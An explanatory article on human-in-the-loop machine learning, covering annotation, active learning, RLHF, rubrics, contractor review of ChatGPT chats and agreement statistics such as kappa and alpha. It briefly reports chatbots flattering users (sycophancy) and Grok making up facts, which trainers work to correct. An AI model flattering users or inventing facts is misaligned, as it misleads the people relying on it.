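# Human-in-the-loop machine learning: what annotators and reviewers do, and the problems they introduce

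## What does "human in the loop" mean in machine learning?

In machine learning, "human in the loop" means that a person's input is a regular step in building, testing or running a system. The person may label comments so that a filter can learn from them, pick the better of two chatbot answers, or approve a decision before it takes effect. These jobs are quite different, and engineers in other fields used the phrase for some of them long before it entered machine learning. Its meaning in machine learning is easiest to see in supervised learning, where a computer program (the model) learns to sort things by using examples that people have already judged.

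### Learning from labelled comments

Developers who want software to detect toxic comments on a website can collect comments, ask people to judge each one "toxic" or "not toxic", and train a model to reproduce the judgements. A list of forbidden words would be inadequate because it would miss misspelled insults and flag comments that quote an insult to complain about it. Each comment is called an item, each judgement is a label, and a person who labels items is an annotator.

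Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, built a filter of this kind for the discussion pages of English Wikipedia, which held 63 million comments. They asked annotators on the crowdsourcing platform Crowdflower whether a comment contained a personal attack or harassment. They had tested several wordings of the question on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. Annotators had to pass a ten-question test to start, and were removed if their accuracy on such questions fell below 70%. At least ten people labelled each of 115,737 comments. Only 0.9% of randomly chosen comments were attacks, too few for a model to learn much from, so most of the labelled comments (78,126) came from users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks. Of those comments, 16.9% were attacks.

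Even when an item has ten labels, the model still needs a single answer to learn. Developers usually choose a gold label, the one label they treat as correct for that item. In the Wikipedia data, a comment counted as an attack if most of its annotators had called it one. Usage of the term varies. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) says that gold labels often come from experts, and reports the term "silver label" for a label chosen by majority vote.

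The researchers then split the labelled data at random. The model learned from three fifths of it, the training set. In the simplest version of their filter, the model counts words or short runs of characters in a comment, multiplies each count by a weight, and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the scores closer to the gold labels across the training set. Another fifth, the development set, was used to choose between versions of the model. The last fifth was the test set, which developers hold back until the end because a model can do well on items it has already seen by memorising them.

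A test score therefore measures agreement with people. Wulczyn and colleagues report that their filter was as good as the pooled judgement of three annotators, measuring both against the labels of another group of annotators. The choice of score also matters. A useless filter that let every comment through would match the gold label on about 99% of randomly chosen Wikipedia comments, because so few are attacks.

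### Annotators and reviewers

An annotator judges an item from scratch, while a reviewer checks a label or output that another person or a machine has already produced. The same person can do both jobs, but a reviewer sees an existing answer before making a judgment, and the reviewer's decision usually takes precedence over the annotator's.

In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) used both roles when they built a hate-speech filter with twenty trained annotators. In the first round, one annotator wrote and labelled an entry, another checked it, and anything the checker marked as wrong went to an expert. The experts received 1,011 entries and threw out 385. For the rest, they settled the label or made small edits to the wording.

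OpenAI had a similar hierarchy for a filter that detects sexual, hateful, violent and other undesired content. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how internal auditors re-examined outside annotators' work. For each category, the auditors checked ten items that annotators had labelled as undesired and ten that the model rated as more likely undesired than not. The team scored the annotators against the auditors' labels, treating the judgement of these final reviewers as "ground truth", the true value of whatever a label is supposed to record.

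The team also used models to check the labels. From time to time it split its training set in half, trained a model on each half, and had each model score the half it had not seen. The team flagged every label that disagreed with the model. Auditors then inspected a random portion of the flagged items, and if more than 30% of the inspected labels were wrong, the whole flagged batch was relabeled.

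### Where the loop is

In the Wikipedia project, people labelled examples, the model learned from them, and the labelling stopped. This process becomes a loop when the model's results determine what people label next and their answers then change the model.

One reason to do this is that relevant examples can be rare. Markov and colleagues found that only 0.04% of the prompts they sampled from OpenAI's users involved self-harm, so an annotator reading at random would read about 2,500 prompts to find each relevant one. Instead, they ran their latest model over a large random sample of real traffic and used its scores to choose items for annotators. They chose some items that scored high for an undesired category and others that scored close to 0.5, where the model was least certain. They also included some random items so that part of the data would still resemble ordinary traffic. Annotators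 labelled the selection, the developers retrained the model, and the new model scored the next sample. This procedure, called active learning, found up to 22 times more undesired items than random selection did.

In a more adversarial loop, Vidgen and colleagues asked annotators to write comments that the current hate-speech model would misclassify. They trained a new model on the results and had the annotators repeat the task against it, for four rounds and 41,255 entries in all. Accuracy on HateCheck, a separate set of tests for hate-speech filters, rose from 60% for the first round's model to 95% for the fourth's.

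Such a loop also changes the data people supply. Some of these annotators started writing template sentences in which only the name of the targeted group varied, partly because this exploited a weakness they had found in the model. The researchers banned the practice. But any dataset built this way still partly records what one particular model got wrong, and its proportions don't match those of the outside world. In this dataset, 54% of the entries were hateful.

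### Three traditions behind one phrase

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses "human in the loop" broadly, for people who take part in a system's operation by giving feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data. It traces the phrase to traditions in aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning.

In the aviation tradition, the person's task is to prevent unintended harm. This tradition comes from the study of supervisory control, which Rahwan (2017) describes in *Society-in-the-Loop*. An operator occasionally programs a computer and continuously receives information from it, while the computer controls the process. The loop is a literal circuit, which Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) trace in *Humanwashing* to early diagrams of remotely operated machines. In these diagrams, readings travel from sensors to a controller and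 instructions travel back to the moving parts, with the human on an extension of the same path. Some aerospace engineers now use the phrase more strictly. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) uses it for systems that take no action without a person's approval, an arrangement that suits slow decisions such as planning a trajectory.

The debate over autonomous weapons centers on human approval. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) sets out the standard vocabulary. With a human "in the loop", a weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command; with a human "on the loop", it acts by itself but a person can override it; with the human "out of the loop", it acts without human input. Rahwan points out that a human in the loop can catch a machine's mistakes and also gives the public someone to hold to account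 when the machine does harm.

*A Survey of Human-in-the-loop for Machine Learning* (2021) defines human-in-the-loop machine learning as training an accurate prediction model at minimum cost by drawing on human knowledge and experience, with no mention of permission or safety. By this definition, many people are in the loop without knowing it. Rahwan gives the example of an email user who marks a message as spam and so helps train the provider's filter.

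All three meanings fit the toxic-comment filter. An annotator who labels last year's comments supplies data. A moderator who reviews the comments the finished filter is unsure about checks output. *Efficient, Uncertainty-based Moderation of Neural Networks Text Classifiers* (2022) contrasts most human-in-the-loop work, which collects labels from people to improve a classifier, with its own method, which sends doubtful cases to people while the classifier is running. If the filter can propose bans but a moderator must approve each one, the moderator authorises an action. The website could truthfully advertise a human in the loop in each case, even though the annotator doesn't stop any particular comment from appearing and the moderator's decisions on bans may not be used to train the filter.

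Wilson and colleagues think this ambiguity does harm, because a phrase that describes training makes systems already in use seem safe. They advise asking whether the person is involved during training or during inference, the stage at which a trained model produces its outputs. They accept that training can be a loop but deny that deployed decision systems contain one, because a decision does not normally feed back into the source of its information. This seems too strong for content filters, since OpenAI's filter drew its next training items from the traffic it was built to screen. But their distinction still matters in practice, because the labelling at OpenAI improved later versions of the filter and did not check the current version's individual decisions.

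AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps with little direction, now combine these traditions. When an agent asks its user for permission to delete a file, the user is supposed to notice any danger and authorise the deletion, and the developer may later use the user's click as training data. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people can sustain this oversight, because they think it wears down the abilities it requires.

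### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A toxic-comment filter picks from two labels, but a chatbot can answer a question in countless ways, many of them good. Nobody can write out a rule that separates the good answers from the bad, though people can often recognise a good answer when they see one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with ChatGPT, uses that ability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks the basic procedure into three steps.

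Developers start with a language model that has only learned to continue text. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model at this stage. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it supplied the right name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling and the calendar. So people first write example requests with suitable answers, and developers train the model to imitate them. This is supervised learning again, with whole answers instead of labels.

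Next, people compare pairs of answers to the same request and mark the better one in each pair. Annotators who score or compare answers are usually called raters. Developers use the raters' choices, called preference data, to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly raters would score any given answer.

In the last step, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Raters don't need to read these answers. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) explains that this matters because learning by trial and error can take hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, far more than people can practically watch. With a reward model, fifteen minutes to five hours of human feedback was enough for most of the tasks in that study. The drawback is that the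 raters' choices, extended by the reward model, also shape answers that no rater saw.

Lambert describes RLHF as only one of several methods developers now use on a language model after its initial training, along with others such as training on problems whose answers a program can verify.

### The label as a reading of a fact

Filters and reward models rest on the same assumption. According to Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, supervised learning assumes that labels accurately measure the concept the model is meant to learn. On this view, a comment either is toxic or is not, and the annotator reads off which, as one reads a thermometer. Disagreement is then noise, and researchers judge label quality by how well annotators agree, an approach that *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) calls traditional. According to *Expert Evaluation and the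 Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), methods that learn from human feedback likewise all assume that human judgements, properly combined, yield a valid training signal, although most of the major RLHF papers do not report how far their annotators agreed.

The assumption is reasonable, since many comments are plainly abusive or plainly harmless, and where the errors are random slips, ten people's slips will tend to cancel out. But most of the comments Wulczyn and colleagues studied did not get a unanimous verdict, and the researchers conceded that for personal attacks there may be no single true answer. Harvey and colleagues argue more generally that the true value behind a label can be unknown or contested, and may not exist. Even a unanimous label can be wrong, since annotators can all misread a concept in the same way.

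Labelling instructions can themselves cause errors. Perspective API, a free toxicity filter that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw developed out of a collaboration with Wikimedia, handled 500 million requests a day at its peak; Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found that the API's published definition of toxicity did not match its labelling instructions. The definition requires a toxic comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to drive people out of a discussion. The instructions let annotators apply the label if either condition held. A rude remark that nobody would leave over is therefore toxic in the training data even though it doesn't meet the definition, however carefully the annotator reads it. Adding more annotators would reduce random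 error but not this kind of error.

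## What do people do at each stage of training and evaluation?

People label comments, compare chatbot answers, choose which examples a model learns from, write answers for it to imitate, set the criteria for grading it, and look for inputs that make it fail. Several surveys have tried to organize these jobs. Most were written before training chatbots on human ratings became an industry, so they are best read as a record of what researchers expected people to do at the time.

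### How the surveys sort the roles

The 2022 survey *Human-in-the-loop machine learning* (Mosqueira-Rey et al.) sorts people's roles by who controls the learning. In active learning, an algorithm selects the items and a person labels them. In interactive machine learning, the person and the system share control, and the person makes small, frequent corrections and sees their effect immediately. In machine teaching, a subject expert decides what the model should learn and how to break it into parts.

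A moderator could help train a toxic-comment filter through active learning, interactive learning or machine teaching. In active learning, she would label whatever comments the system sent her. In interactive learning, she might correct the score of one comment, see how the scores of similar comments changed, and then correct another. In machine teaching, she might first divide "toxic" into insults and threats, set aside comments that merely quote an insult, and pick examples of each category.

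Machine teaching resembles some current work on language models. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes how Bettina Blass, a freelance journalist in Germany, spent a year and a half with a start-up whose tool turns press releases and police alerts into news articles. She wrote the rules for the tool, including conventions any journalist knows, such as putting the most important facts first.

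Sorting methods by who has control shows how much one person's judgement can shape a model. But the raters in RLHF don't fit clearly into this scheme, because the company usually decides which answers to compare, rather than the rater or the model.

*A Survey of Human-in-the-loop for Machine Learning* sorts research into three groups by where people step in during development: work on the data, intervention in model training, and the design of whole systems around human input. It draws on papers since 1990 that Google Scholar returned for "human-in-the-loop" and "machine learning". Much of the work happens before training starts, and the survey cites estimates that data scientists spend about 80% of their time processing data. Its tables mostly report gains in system performance, such as a rise from 88% to 94% in the share of anomalous records found, and give little information about the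 people who did the work. The groups also overlap. For example, the annotators who labelled the items that OpenAI's content filter classified with the least confidence were both processing data and intervening in training.

*Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning* (Wang, Guo and Chen, 2022) divides development into preparing data, building the model, and assessing and explaining it, and lists the people involved in each phase, from crowd workers to engineers. In one example, researchers built an online game to help a model tell apart two similar woodpeckers. Players chose small circular regions of a picture to reveal, which identified the details that distinguish the species. Large neural networks now learn most such details from the data, and developers seldom pay people to point them out. *Putting Humans in the Natural Language Processing Loop* (Wang, Choi and colleagues, 2021) covers only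 language systems and sorts them by task, goal, type of interaction, and how the system learns from feedback.

The most practical scheme is a catalogue for software developers. Andersen and Maalej (2023), in *Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop*, describe ten reusable arrangements, most of them with the person's role and a list of known difficulties. Four concern training:

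- in active learning, people label items that an algorithm selects;
- in visual interactive learning, they choose the items themselves from a chart that places similar items close together;
- in "Trick the Model", they look for inputs that the model gets wrong;
- in prompt-based learning, they write instructions for a large model that has already had general training.

Four more patterns apply once the system is running. An expert makes decisions with the help of the model's recommendations, a moderator handles the cases the model is unsure of, users correct outputs as they use the system, or developers regularly retrain the model on new labels. The last two patterns, explaining individual predictions to people and asking several people to label the same item, can be combined with any of the others.

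Andersen and Maalej acknowledge drawbacks, for instance that active learning tends to be boring and tedious at scale. They built their catalogue from their own experience and the first 100 results of a web search, and they call it "likely incomplete". They deliberately left out data scientists and engineers. More important here, feedback in the catalogue is usually a label or a correction to one. Although the catalogue appeared after ChatGPT, none of its ten patterns has a person compare two long answers, write a model answer or set out criteria for a good one, and these tasks are now large parts of the job.

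### Active learning, step by step

In active learning, a model scores unlabelled items, annotators label a selection, and developers retrain the model, as OpenAI did for its content filter. The cycle starts from a small labelled set and repeats until the budget runs out or the model is accurate enough. A program chooses which items people label by ranking them according to how much the model would probably learn from each label, and annotators label the top few.

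The usual ranking method is uncertainty sampling. Write p(x) for the model's estimate of the probability that comment x is toxic. The model's best guess is whichever label has the higher probability, and its uncertainty is the probability that this guess is wrong:

u(x) = 1 − max(p(x), 1 − p(x))

The program picks the comment with the largest uncertainty, u(x). Suppose three comments have toxicity scores of 0.95, 0.52 and 0.10. The model's best guess for the first is "toxic", with an uncertainty of 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. Its best guess for the second is also "toxic", with an uncertainty of 0.48. Its best guess for the third is "not toxic", with probability 0.90, so the uncertainty is 0.10. The program therefore sends the second comment to the annotator. A label for the first would most likely confirm the model's prediction and change the model very little.

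The saving can be large, as OpenAI found when it searched for rare kinds of harmful content. But the basic procedure treats each answer as true, and Andersen and Maalej, like much of the literature, call the person who answers an "oracle".

A comment may score 0.52 because the model was trained on too few comments like it. If the cause is new slang, a label from anyone who knows the slang will help. But the comment may also score 0.52 because people themselves disagree about it. The score alone doesn't distinguish between these cases, so a procedure that selects uncertain items will tend to send annotators a disproportionate number of disputed ones, where a single person's answer is least dependable.

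Suppose that 60% of qualified annotators would call the second comment toxic and 40% would not. If one annotator labels it, there is a 40% chance that the training set will record the minority view as fact. Taking the majority label from five annotators lowers that chance only to about 32% and costs five times as much. The retrained model then adjusts its boundary between toxic and not toxic to fit this label. In the basic procedure, the comment has left the unlabelled pool, so nobody will look at it again. Similar comments still score near 0.5, so the program keeps selecting them for labelling, even though more labels cannot settle the disagreement. Random selection would at least have mixed the disputed comments with many easy ones.

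Uncertainty sampling also misses mistakes that the model makes with high confidence. If the third comment is a coded insult, its score of 0.10 keeps it at the back of the queue. In "Trick the Model", people address this problem by searching for inputs that the model gets wrong with high confidence, then supplying new examples to correct it. OpenAI addressed it by adding high-scoring and random items to the uncertain ones.

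In the pattern Andersen and Maalej call "Crowd Agreement", several people label each item. This deals with careless mistakes better than with real differences of opinion. It also reduces the savings that active learning is meant to provide.

### Writing and comparing answers

People first contributed to chatbot training by writing answers for a model to imitate. Lambert reports that models now write most of these answers. Stronger models now produce better answers than most human writers can supply in bulk, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Besides comparing answers, people now mainly write requests for the model to answer, which determine the topics it practises, and work on tasks at the limit of what models can do.

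Comparing answers has lasted better. A rater typically marks a point on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better" instead of simply picking a winner. Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which ruled out ties. In at least one of these, the developers reduced each rating to which answer won before they trained the reward model. The winner may still be wrong, because when both answers contain errors, the rater picks the one that is less wrong.

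Comparisons also go out of date because each model has its own phrasing and typical mistakes. Lambert explains that raters' choices are most useful when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one. A company therefore needs new comparisons as its model changes, whereas a written answer can be used for many models. According to Lambert, a typical contract with a data supplier provides weekly deliveries for six weeks, and a small contract costs about $500,000. A single comparison costs a dollar or more, and sometimes over ten.

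### Project Lily

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media in September 2026, gives an unusually detailed account of a project in which OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT users' conversations and judge the chatbot's replies. The article draws on leaked instruction guides, internal messages and real prompts. The project's aims include making ChatGPT less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter and agree) and discouraging it from presenting itself as human.

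A contractor chooses a task from a dashboard and works through it in three stages. The first is to read a real user's prompt, which can include a whole conversation. A "user memories summary" sometimes appears above the prompt and describes what that person has used the chatbot for before.

Next, the contractor writes a summary of what the user seems to be asking ChatGPT to do. This step would have been unusual in older annotation work, where the item was complete in itself. Here, the contractor has to infer what the user wants, because the user isn't there to explain. If a student pastes in an essay and asks whether it is good, an answer full of criticism is excellent for someone who wants to improve it but poor for someone who has already handed it in and wants reassurance. The contractor has to decide which of these the student is, and that decision may determine which answer they rate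 best.

In the third stage, contractors rate and critique a set of replies generated by ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's guide, replies should grasp the user's intent, give accurate help, and be "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The critique records what was wrong with a reply, which a rating alone does not. Similarly, someone who later finds a rating strange can use the written summary to see whether the contractor misjudged the reply or misunderstood the request.

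Users sometimes rate the answers themselves by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. But Lambert asks whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the answers to it, since that person may reward flattery. Outsiders have less reason to feel flattered, but they more often have to guess what the prompt's writer wanted. For a project that aims to reduce sycophancy, outsiders seem the better choice, and the summary of intent shows what they guessed.

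### Strangers reading private chats

The same arrangement creates a privacy problem. People use ChatGPT as a therapist or confidant, and some prompts Cox saw asked the chatbot to keep their contents private. The dashboard does not show usernames, and OpenAI runs conversations through a model called Privacy Filter, which is supposed to find and remove personal details. The company acknowledges that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and can remove too little when context is limited. The memory summary may add more details, sometimes including where the user may live. Contractors have instructions to escalate any task that contains personal information, but they see the information before they can escalate it.

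Better filtering would help only up to a point, because contractors need to know something about a user to work out what that user wants. Details of someone's illness or marriage may be what makes one reply better than another, so removing them protects the user but makes the rating less reliable.

OpenAI discloses the practice, but not where most users would look. In the early December 2026 version of a help page about consumer data, OpenAI lists improving its models among the reasons authorised staff and outside service providers may access conversations, unless the user has opted out. By default, OpenAI trains on consumer chats but not on data from business accounts. It does not train on temporary chats. Users could easily overlook one exception to the opt-out. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if a user who has opted out presses thumbs up or thumbs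 down, the company may still use the entire conversation for training.

One person who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor analysing their chats. Cox asked OpenAI where it tells users about this, and the company did not answer before publication but later pointed to a help page. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) argues that telling users matters in Europe because the EU's Court of Justice held in September 2025 that a company's duty to inform people applies when it collects their data. In Constantin's view, this is true whether or not the contractor could identify who wrote the prompt. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users have filed a proposed class action in the United States, alleging that OpenAI misled them about how private their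 conversations were.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic uses human reviewers. It told 404 Media that they review chats from users who turn on the relevant setting, after account identifiers are removed. Google's Gemini displays a notice that people review some saved chats. The default setting affects the data as well as the users. If sharing is on by default, reviewers see a broad range of consumer conversations but few from businesses, whereas if users must opt in, reviewers see only volunteers' conversations.

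### Rubrics and the move to professionals

A rating measures the quality of one answer, but a developer can use a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good answer to a particular request, to score any number of answers. Lambert gives the example of a museum curator who asks for five obscure artifacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. Some of the rubric's ten criteria are hard rules, which require exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period. Others are principles, such as clear organisation and leaving out irrelevant detail.

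During training, an LLM judge, a language model that scores answers in place of a person, checks each answer from the model being trained against the criteria. A simple way to score an answer is to give each criterion a weight and add up the weights of the criteria the answer meets. If the five artifacts are worth 5 points, the descriptions 3 and the clear prose 2, an answer with five artifacts and clear prose but no descriptions scores 7 out of 10.

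With a rubric, a few hours of an expert's time can guide a great deal of training, but the expert's oversights are also repeated throughout that training. The museum rubric, for example, has no hard rule against describing a convincing but invented artifact, and it mentions accuracy in only one of its principles, alongside good organisation. A rater comparing two answers might have wondered whether the artifact existed.

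AI companies now look for professionals largely because of rubrics. 科技迷M (2026), in the Chinese-language feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), explains that a program can check automatically whether code runs, so a model can learn to write code by trial and error, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or advertising copy. Chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but were not reliable enough for real work, so AI companies paid professionals billions of dollars in all to write down what it takes to do a job well.

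The feature follows a writer, given the pseudonym Katya, who had lost her content marketing work to AI. She joined a project at Mercor, a company that sells training data, where several hundred people were inventing questions users might ask a chatbot. For each question, they wrote an ideal answer and a detailed list of what made it ideal. One task took hours. Managers called the customer only "the client", so Katya never learned whose model she was training. Mercor began in 2023 as a recruitment service that matched technology companies with engineers abroad, and changed its business after AI developers kept asking it for experts to produce data. It reports that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week.

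As models improve, they also increase the need for expert raters. When chatbots wrote clumsy paragraphs, any fluent reader could pick the better of two. Now two answers to a tax question may both be fluent and plausible, and a rater who doesn't know tax law can judge little except their style. Lambert notes that buyers have to book annotators for mathematics and programming weeks in advance.

Companies also needed people willing to do the work. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups paying white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to models. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists who takes these jobs: professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who want extra income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Some companies are therefore hiring people, such as Katya, from occupations that AI has already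 disrupted.

Professionals still do some of the older kind of work, which may not call for their professional background. Bisma Farooq, a journalist in India interviewed by the Reuters Institute, anonymised images, identified languages and flagged incorrect wording for Invisible Technologies. Her pay depended on how many tasks she finished.

### Probing, grading and checking

Some people are hired to find a model's weaknesses. The oldest version of this job is writing inputs designed to fool a classifier, as Vidgen and colleagues' annotators did with hate speech. Chatbots fail in more varied ways, and tracing the causes is a separate task. Khaleda Khan, who spent six months training xAI's chatbot Grok, told the Reuters Institute that much of her work was tracing how the model had reached an answer and correcting it when it made up facts, especially about politics, crime and breaking news.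 She also corrected its transcriptions of speech in different accents.

Grading for an evaluation is much like rating for training, but the grades are used to measure a model instead of changing it. After her first project ended, Katya graded a chatbot's conversations with real users on points such as tone and whether the chatbot had followed instructions. Many of the users seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. At Meta, another journalist, Darius Osborne, labels whether AI-generated videos meet quality standards, looking for visual flaws and inappropriate content. It is not always clear which purpose a rating serves. Lambert points out that when a product asks its users to choose between two answers, the company may use the choice to train its next model or only to compare its existing models. LLM judges now do much of the routine scoring, while people still create the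 test questions and the reference answers.

Finally, people check other people's work. Other workers reviewed Katya's questions, answers and rubrics, much as OpenAI's auditors re-examined outside annotators' labels for its content filter. Checking matters most at the start of a project. In the contracts that Lambert describes, the buyer and supplier spend part of the first weeks on calibration, refining the instructions, and buyers expect to throw away a larger share of the early batches.

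A reviewer can usually tell whether an annotator broke a rule in the guide, but it is much harder to tell what the annotator's choices were based on where the rules left room for judgement. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional raters told to apply a company's preferences do so or fall back on their own values.

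## How is disagreement between annotators measured, and where does it come from?

The simplest way to measure disagreement between annotators is to give two people the same items and calculate the proportion of labels that match, called raw agreement. If two annotators give the same label to 90 of 100 comments, their raw agreement is 90%. But two people who label at random will also match on some items, and on most of them if both nearly always choose the same label. Researchers therefore usually report an agreement coefficient, which corrects for the matches expected by chance.

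### Kappa and alpha

Suppose that two annotators both call 5 of 100 comments toxic, both call 85 fine, and split on the other 10, with each of them calling 5 of those 10 toxic. Each annotator has then used "toxic" 10 times and "fine" 90 times. If they had kept these proportions but assigned the labels at random, both would have chosen "toxic" for 1% of the comments (0.1 × 0.1) and "fine" for 81% (0.9 × 0.9). Chance agreement is the sum, 82%. Cohen's kappa compares this figure, Pe, with the raw agreement, Po:

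κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Kappa is the amount by which the annotators' agreement exceeded chance, divided by the most it could have exceeded chance. Here the observed agreement is 0.90 and the agreement expected by chance is 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative when annotators agree less often than they would by chance.

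Suppose instead that both annotators call 45 comments toxic, both call 45 fine, and they disagree on the other 10, with each again calling five of those toxic. Raw agreement is still 90%, but each annotator has used each label half the time, so chance agreement is only 50% and kappa is 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.80. The difference matters for finding toxic comments, because the annotators agreed on 45 of the 55 comments that at least one of them called toxic, compared with 5 of 15 in the earlier set.

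Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. In the set with few toxic comments, Do is 0.10. De is how often two labels drawn at random from all 200 (20 "toxic" and 180 "fine") would differ, which is 18.1% of the time. Alpha is then 1 − 0.10 / 0.181, or 0.45. When two annotators have labelled every item, alpha is close to kappa but not identical, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, describes them as equivalent. The difference grows when one annotator is stricter than the other. If one annotator had called all 10 disputed comments toxic and the other none, alpha would have stayed the same, but kappa would have risen to 0.46 because chance agreement would have been lower.

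The main advantage of alpha is that it works with any number of annotators, with items that some annotators skipped, and with scales on which a 4 against a 5 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Fleiss's kappa also handles more than two annotators, but every item must have the same number of labels.

### Reading the numbers

Two sets of labels can have nearly the same raw agreement but different kappas. Hemmatian, Hadjarab and colleagues (2026), in *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)*, collected 527 million Reddit posts about social groups. To train a filter for irrelevant posts, they had two raters judge about 1,500 posts per topic, deciding whether each post was about the topic or only contained one of its keywords. The raters agreed on 90.6% of posts for age and 89.6% for body weight, but kappa was .812 for age and .690 for body weight.

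Chance agreement, calculated from these figures, was about 50% for age and 66% for body weight, so the labels for body weight must have been more lopsided. Hemmatian and colleagues attribute the lower kappa to a difference in how often the two raters used each label. That explanation seems incomplete because, at a given level of raw agreement, such a difference raises kappa slightly, as in the example of the stricter annotator. The lopsided labels probably account for more of the gap in kappa.

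When one label is very rare, kappa can be 0 even though two annotators almost always agree. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), on posts from Myanmar, gives the example of 100 posts of which one is hateful. If one annotator spots it and the other marks all 100 as harmless, they agree 99% of the time and their kappa is 0. In the final check of the ISAAC posts about age, two raters agreed on 98 of 100 posts and also had a kappa of 0. The zero reflects the fact that the two never picked out the same post, but one or two such posts are too few to show whether they could.

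Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is more stable when one label is much more common than the others. For the 100 comments with few toxic ones, AC1 is 0.88, twice the kappa of 0.44. Both figures are calculated correctly, but a reader who sees only one of them, without the raw agreement and how often each annotator used each label, can easily be misled.

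Verbal grades for these scores have the same weakness. A popular scale calls a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect", so the ISAAC labels for body weight and age get different grades. James notes that not all researchers accept such cut-offs and recommends giving a confidence interval, the range in which the true value probably lies. For the kappa of 0.44, which was calculated from only 100 comments, a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.15 to 0.75.

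### Why agreement does not show that labels are correct

An agreement coefficient such as kappa measures reliability, meaning how consistently people apply a scheme. It doesn't measure validity, meaning whether the labels capture the intended concept, because it compares annotators only with each other. For example, two annotators who label every comment with a swear word toxic and every other comment fine will have a kappa of 1, but they will mislabel friendly swearing and polite threats.

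This makes agreement a risky target. Choosing the wording that produces the most agreement, as the Wikipedia researchers did, is a sensible way to remove confusion, but it can also favour a question that is easy to answer over one that is closer to the concept. James warns that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement, and so can experts who share a blind spot.

Annotators can also give an item the same label while interpreting it differently. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, asked annotators to explain their labels in natural language inference, a task in which people read two statements and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In about 13% of the data, annotators chose the same label but understood the text differently. The annotators' labels also varied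 on 12 items that had received unanimous labels in an earlier dataset, so even unanimous agreement may depend on who the annotators are.

### Three sources of disagreement

Disagreement can come from the annotator, from the item, or from the guidelines and the setting in which people work.

*Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) contains a clear case of an annotator effect. In the third round of labelling, a new annotator joined two returning ones and marked 66.7% of the items as showing stigma, compared with 30.0% and 24.7% for the other two. Agreement among the three fell to 39%, and the newcomer's AC1 with each of the others was about 0.1, barely above chance. A difference this large and consistent suggests that the annotators, rather than a few hard items, caused the disagreement, but it does not show who was right. The newcomer may have misunderstood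 the task, or the other two may have developed a shared habit that the guidelines did not require. Differences in knowledge, identity and beliefs can also make one annotator's labels differ consistently from another's.

Some items can divide even very similar annotators. In *Challenges in Annotating Datasets to Quantify Bias in Under-represented Society*, Yogarajan, Dobbie and colleagues (2023) had a language model complete sentences about ethnic groups in New Zealand. Three annotators then judged whether each text's portrayal of the person was positive, negative, neutral or unclear. All three were men between 20 and 40 with at least a master's degree and some knowledge of language models, but they all agreed on only 96 of 285 texts. One disputed text described a person as very nice to work with, then added that the family had been in contact with the police since "the incident". The text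 doesn't make clear whether the police were helping the family or investigating it.

The guidelines probably contributed too, because they gave annotators only a short definition and two examples. Vague guidelines typically cause disagreement mainly on ambiguous items, and a more detailed rule can settle some of these.

The form of the question also affects agreement. *Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020) reports a pilot in Malta in which one group of annotators answered yes or no, using the definition of hate speech in the Maltese Criminal Code. Another group worked through a scheme with several levels, and the researchers inferred a yes or no from their answers. Fleiss's kappa was 0.54 for the yes-or-no question and 0.69 for the multi-level scheme. The groups were made up of different people, which may explain part of the gap.

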